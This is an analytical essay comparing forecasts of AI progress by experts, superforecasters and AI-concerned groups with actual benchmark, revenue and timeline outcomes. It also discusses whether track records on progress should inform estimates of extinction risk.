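Experts continued to underestimate AI progress after 2022. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems on a difficult programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33% by the time the institute published the results in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute concluded that the median expert "is substantially underestimating" progress on such tests.

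A reader's comment below the article makes the result less dramatic. The set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three different problems. A score based on so few problems is also imprecise. If the problems were a random sample of similar ones, the model's true success rate could be from about 15% to 58%. The median expert's forecast for 2026 was roughly at the low end of that range.

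The panel's forecasts from spring 2026 are harder to excuse this way. Both experts and superforecasters expected the length of software tasks that AI could complete to grow from 1.5 hours to about 3.5 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that before the survey closed, METR had published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the growth expected for the year had therefore happened with more than seven months left.

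Superforecasters seem to have changed their views more than experts have. On a ten-level scale of how much AI will affect society by 2040, where level 8 is comparable to electricity, superforecasters who answered both times raised their average from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters also gave a slightly earlier median date for artificial general intelligence, 2047 compared with 2050 for experts, under a demanding definition that covers every mainly non-physical occupation. Many superforecasters may therefore no longer hold the tournament forecasts that critics use to show that they expect AI to progress too slowly.

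Superforecasters were probably closer than experts in predicting when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting. In a LEAP survey quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. By July 2026, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI had already matched superforecasters on an evolving set of questions, according to Hindustan Times. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, had warned that many of the test's questions were about weather, sport and finance, where AI benefits from easy access to data.

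### How the worried forecasters did

People who expect advanced AI soon and fear it also have a forecasting record. At the start of 2025, 421 people predicted that year's AI progress in a survey by the website AI Digest. Most found the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X, and most of those with experience in AI had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published a review of their forecasts, written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

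| Measure | Around the time of the forecast | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
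| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters did well on test scores. They were nearly exact on two, underestimated two and overestimated one. They missed badly on revenue, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. The three companies' revenue was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, but even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion. They also expected far more public concern than there was, perhaps because people immersed in AI easily overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it.

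Their forecasts of OpenAI's own risk ratings were mediocre. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for help with biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill.

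The review also compared respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. Those who expected it later predicted lower scores and were slightly more accurate, though the difference could be due to chance. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, came third out of the 421, so people can be concerned about AI and still forecast it well, though the survey doesn't show that concern makes them better at it.

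### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

The scenario *AI 2027* erred in the opposite direction on several points. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, compared its 2025 predictions with events in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and concluded that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the predicted pace. It had expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best result was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario, but its revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

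The project graded its own forecast, which invites suspicion, but it calculated its average in a fairly unflattering way. Averaging the 15 predictions individually would have given 75%. The writers averaged by category instead because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which they consider less important than what AI can do with it. One result depends on which version of the forecast is used. On METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, progress was at 104% of the pace in a central version of the project's model, but only 66% of the pace in its published graph, which contained an error.

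The AI Futures Project also did badly at forecasting how much AI would speed up AI research. After *AI 2027* appeared, a METR trial found that open-source developers took longer on their tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools. The project then lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start of 2025. In a reply to a reader, it said that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. The poor grade therefore comes largely from a starting estimate that was too high, and progress during 2025 may have been faster than the grade suggests.

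At 65% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, its rapid rise from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. Its writers expect computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, which would move the rise to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their own expected dates moved later during 2025, then slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026). All these dates are still far earlier than the LEAP experts' date of 2050 for general AI, so *AI 2027* could be too early and still turn out more accurate than the median expert.

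Evidence from biology gives a different reason to avoid overestimating AI. OpenAI's decision to raise its rating surprised forecasters who had doubted that AI would give non-experts much help with dangerous biology. But in a 2025 laboratory trial, AI gave novices no significant help on the main measure. Anyone who had predicted a large practical benefit for novices that year would have been wrong on that measure, even if they had correctly predicted OpenAI's rating. The two results are compatible because a company can raise a rating as a precaution, a trial can miss a modest effect, and this trial used older models than GPT-5.2, which is good enough to justify the rating according to Epoch AI's review.

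Between 2025 and 2026, Metaculus users also pushed back their expected date for "weakly general AI". Their earlier forecast hasn't been scored as an error, because the milestone hasn't been reached, and some delay is natural when a year passes without it. If AI had the same 50% chance of reaching the milestone in any two-year period, the median date in January 2025 would be January 2027. After a year without success, it would be January 2028, even if nobody had learned anything to suggest that AI was progressing more slowly than they thought. Over a longer period, Metaculus estimates for weak and strong versions of general AI have gone from about 50 years away to about five, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

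### From test scores to extinction

A correct forecast of a test score is evidence that someone understands how quickly AI's abilities are improving. Nobody can check an estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 in the same way. Nobody could compare the estimates after an extinction, and if humanity survives the century, estimates of 0.38% and 3% will both look reasonable.

There are still good reasons to give weight to a forecasting record. The habits behind superforecasters' records, such as weighing evidence and resisting persuasive stories, should help with any uncertain question. Estimates of risk also depend on beliefs about progress. A forecaster who gave AI a 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold by 2025 probably expected AI to progress slowly enough for people to have plenty of time to correct mistakes. If that expectation was wrong, the extinction estimate based on it deserves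 less trust. And since no expert has a record of forecasting extinction, the alternative to using an indirect record may be to rely on reputation or eloquence, which are worse guides.

But correcting someone's view of AI progress may hardly change their view of the danger. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration already thought highly capable AI 90% likely by 2100, yet put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.12%. If all of that risk depended on such AI arriving, becoming certain that it would arrive would raise their estimate only to about 0.13%. To get near the concerned group's 20%, they would have to change their minds about what happens afterwards. Defenders of track records can reasonably reply that the speed of progress affects what happens afterwards, because a faster arrival leaves less time for alignment research and new laws. However, forecasts of test scores don't show how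 much difference the lost time would make.

A question's time horizon and subject matter too. Mellers and her colleagues tested forecasts up to 300 days ahead, while a forecast for 2100 looks more than 70 years ahead. Good accuracy across many forecasts can also hide weaknesses in particular subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The analysis found that events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but that the forecasts had systematic errors in some highly consequential areas.

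AI forecasters also raise the question of whether a good record is enough to make someone an authority on extinction. An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, in September 2026, and other systems came second and fifth. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Much of the debate about existential risk is conditional, since it concerns what would happen if advanced AI arrived.

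Low probabilities also make it hard to tell which forecaster is more accurate. If many independent events each had a true 3% chance of happening, and one forecaster said 3% every time while another said 0.38%, their expected Brier scores would differ by only 0.0007. It would take about 700 events before that difference was twice as large as its random error. The first forecaster's probability would be nearly eight times the second's, but a tournament with 38 answered questions on mixed subjects would have almost no chance of showing which was right.

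People can also agree on the scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI's review contrasts Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize and expects general AI to take decades. They disagree mainly about whether high benchmark scores mean AI is close to doing people's real work. A comment on LessWrong's copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* raises a similar problem with alignment, pointing out that people can rigorously grade forecasts of benchmarks and revenue but can't grade the claim that a model is aligned "until something goes properly wrong".

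The record so far therefore gives good reason to distrust anyone who confidently expects slow progress on AI tests, and some reason to distrust the fastest published timetables. It gives much less reason to prefer one group's extinction estimates over another's. The next large set of tournament questions will have answers in 2030. The institute plans to check then whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on existential risk. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.
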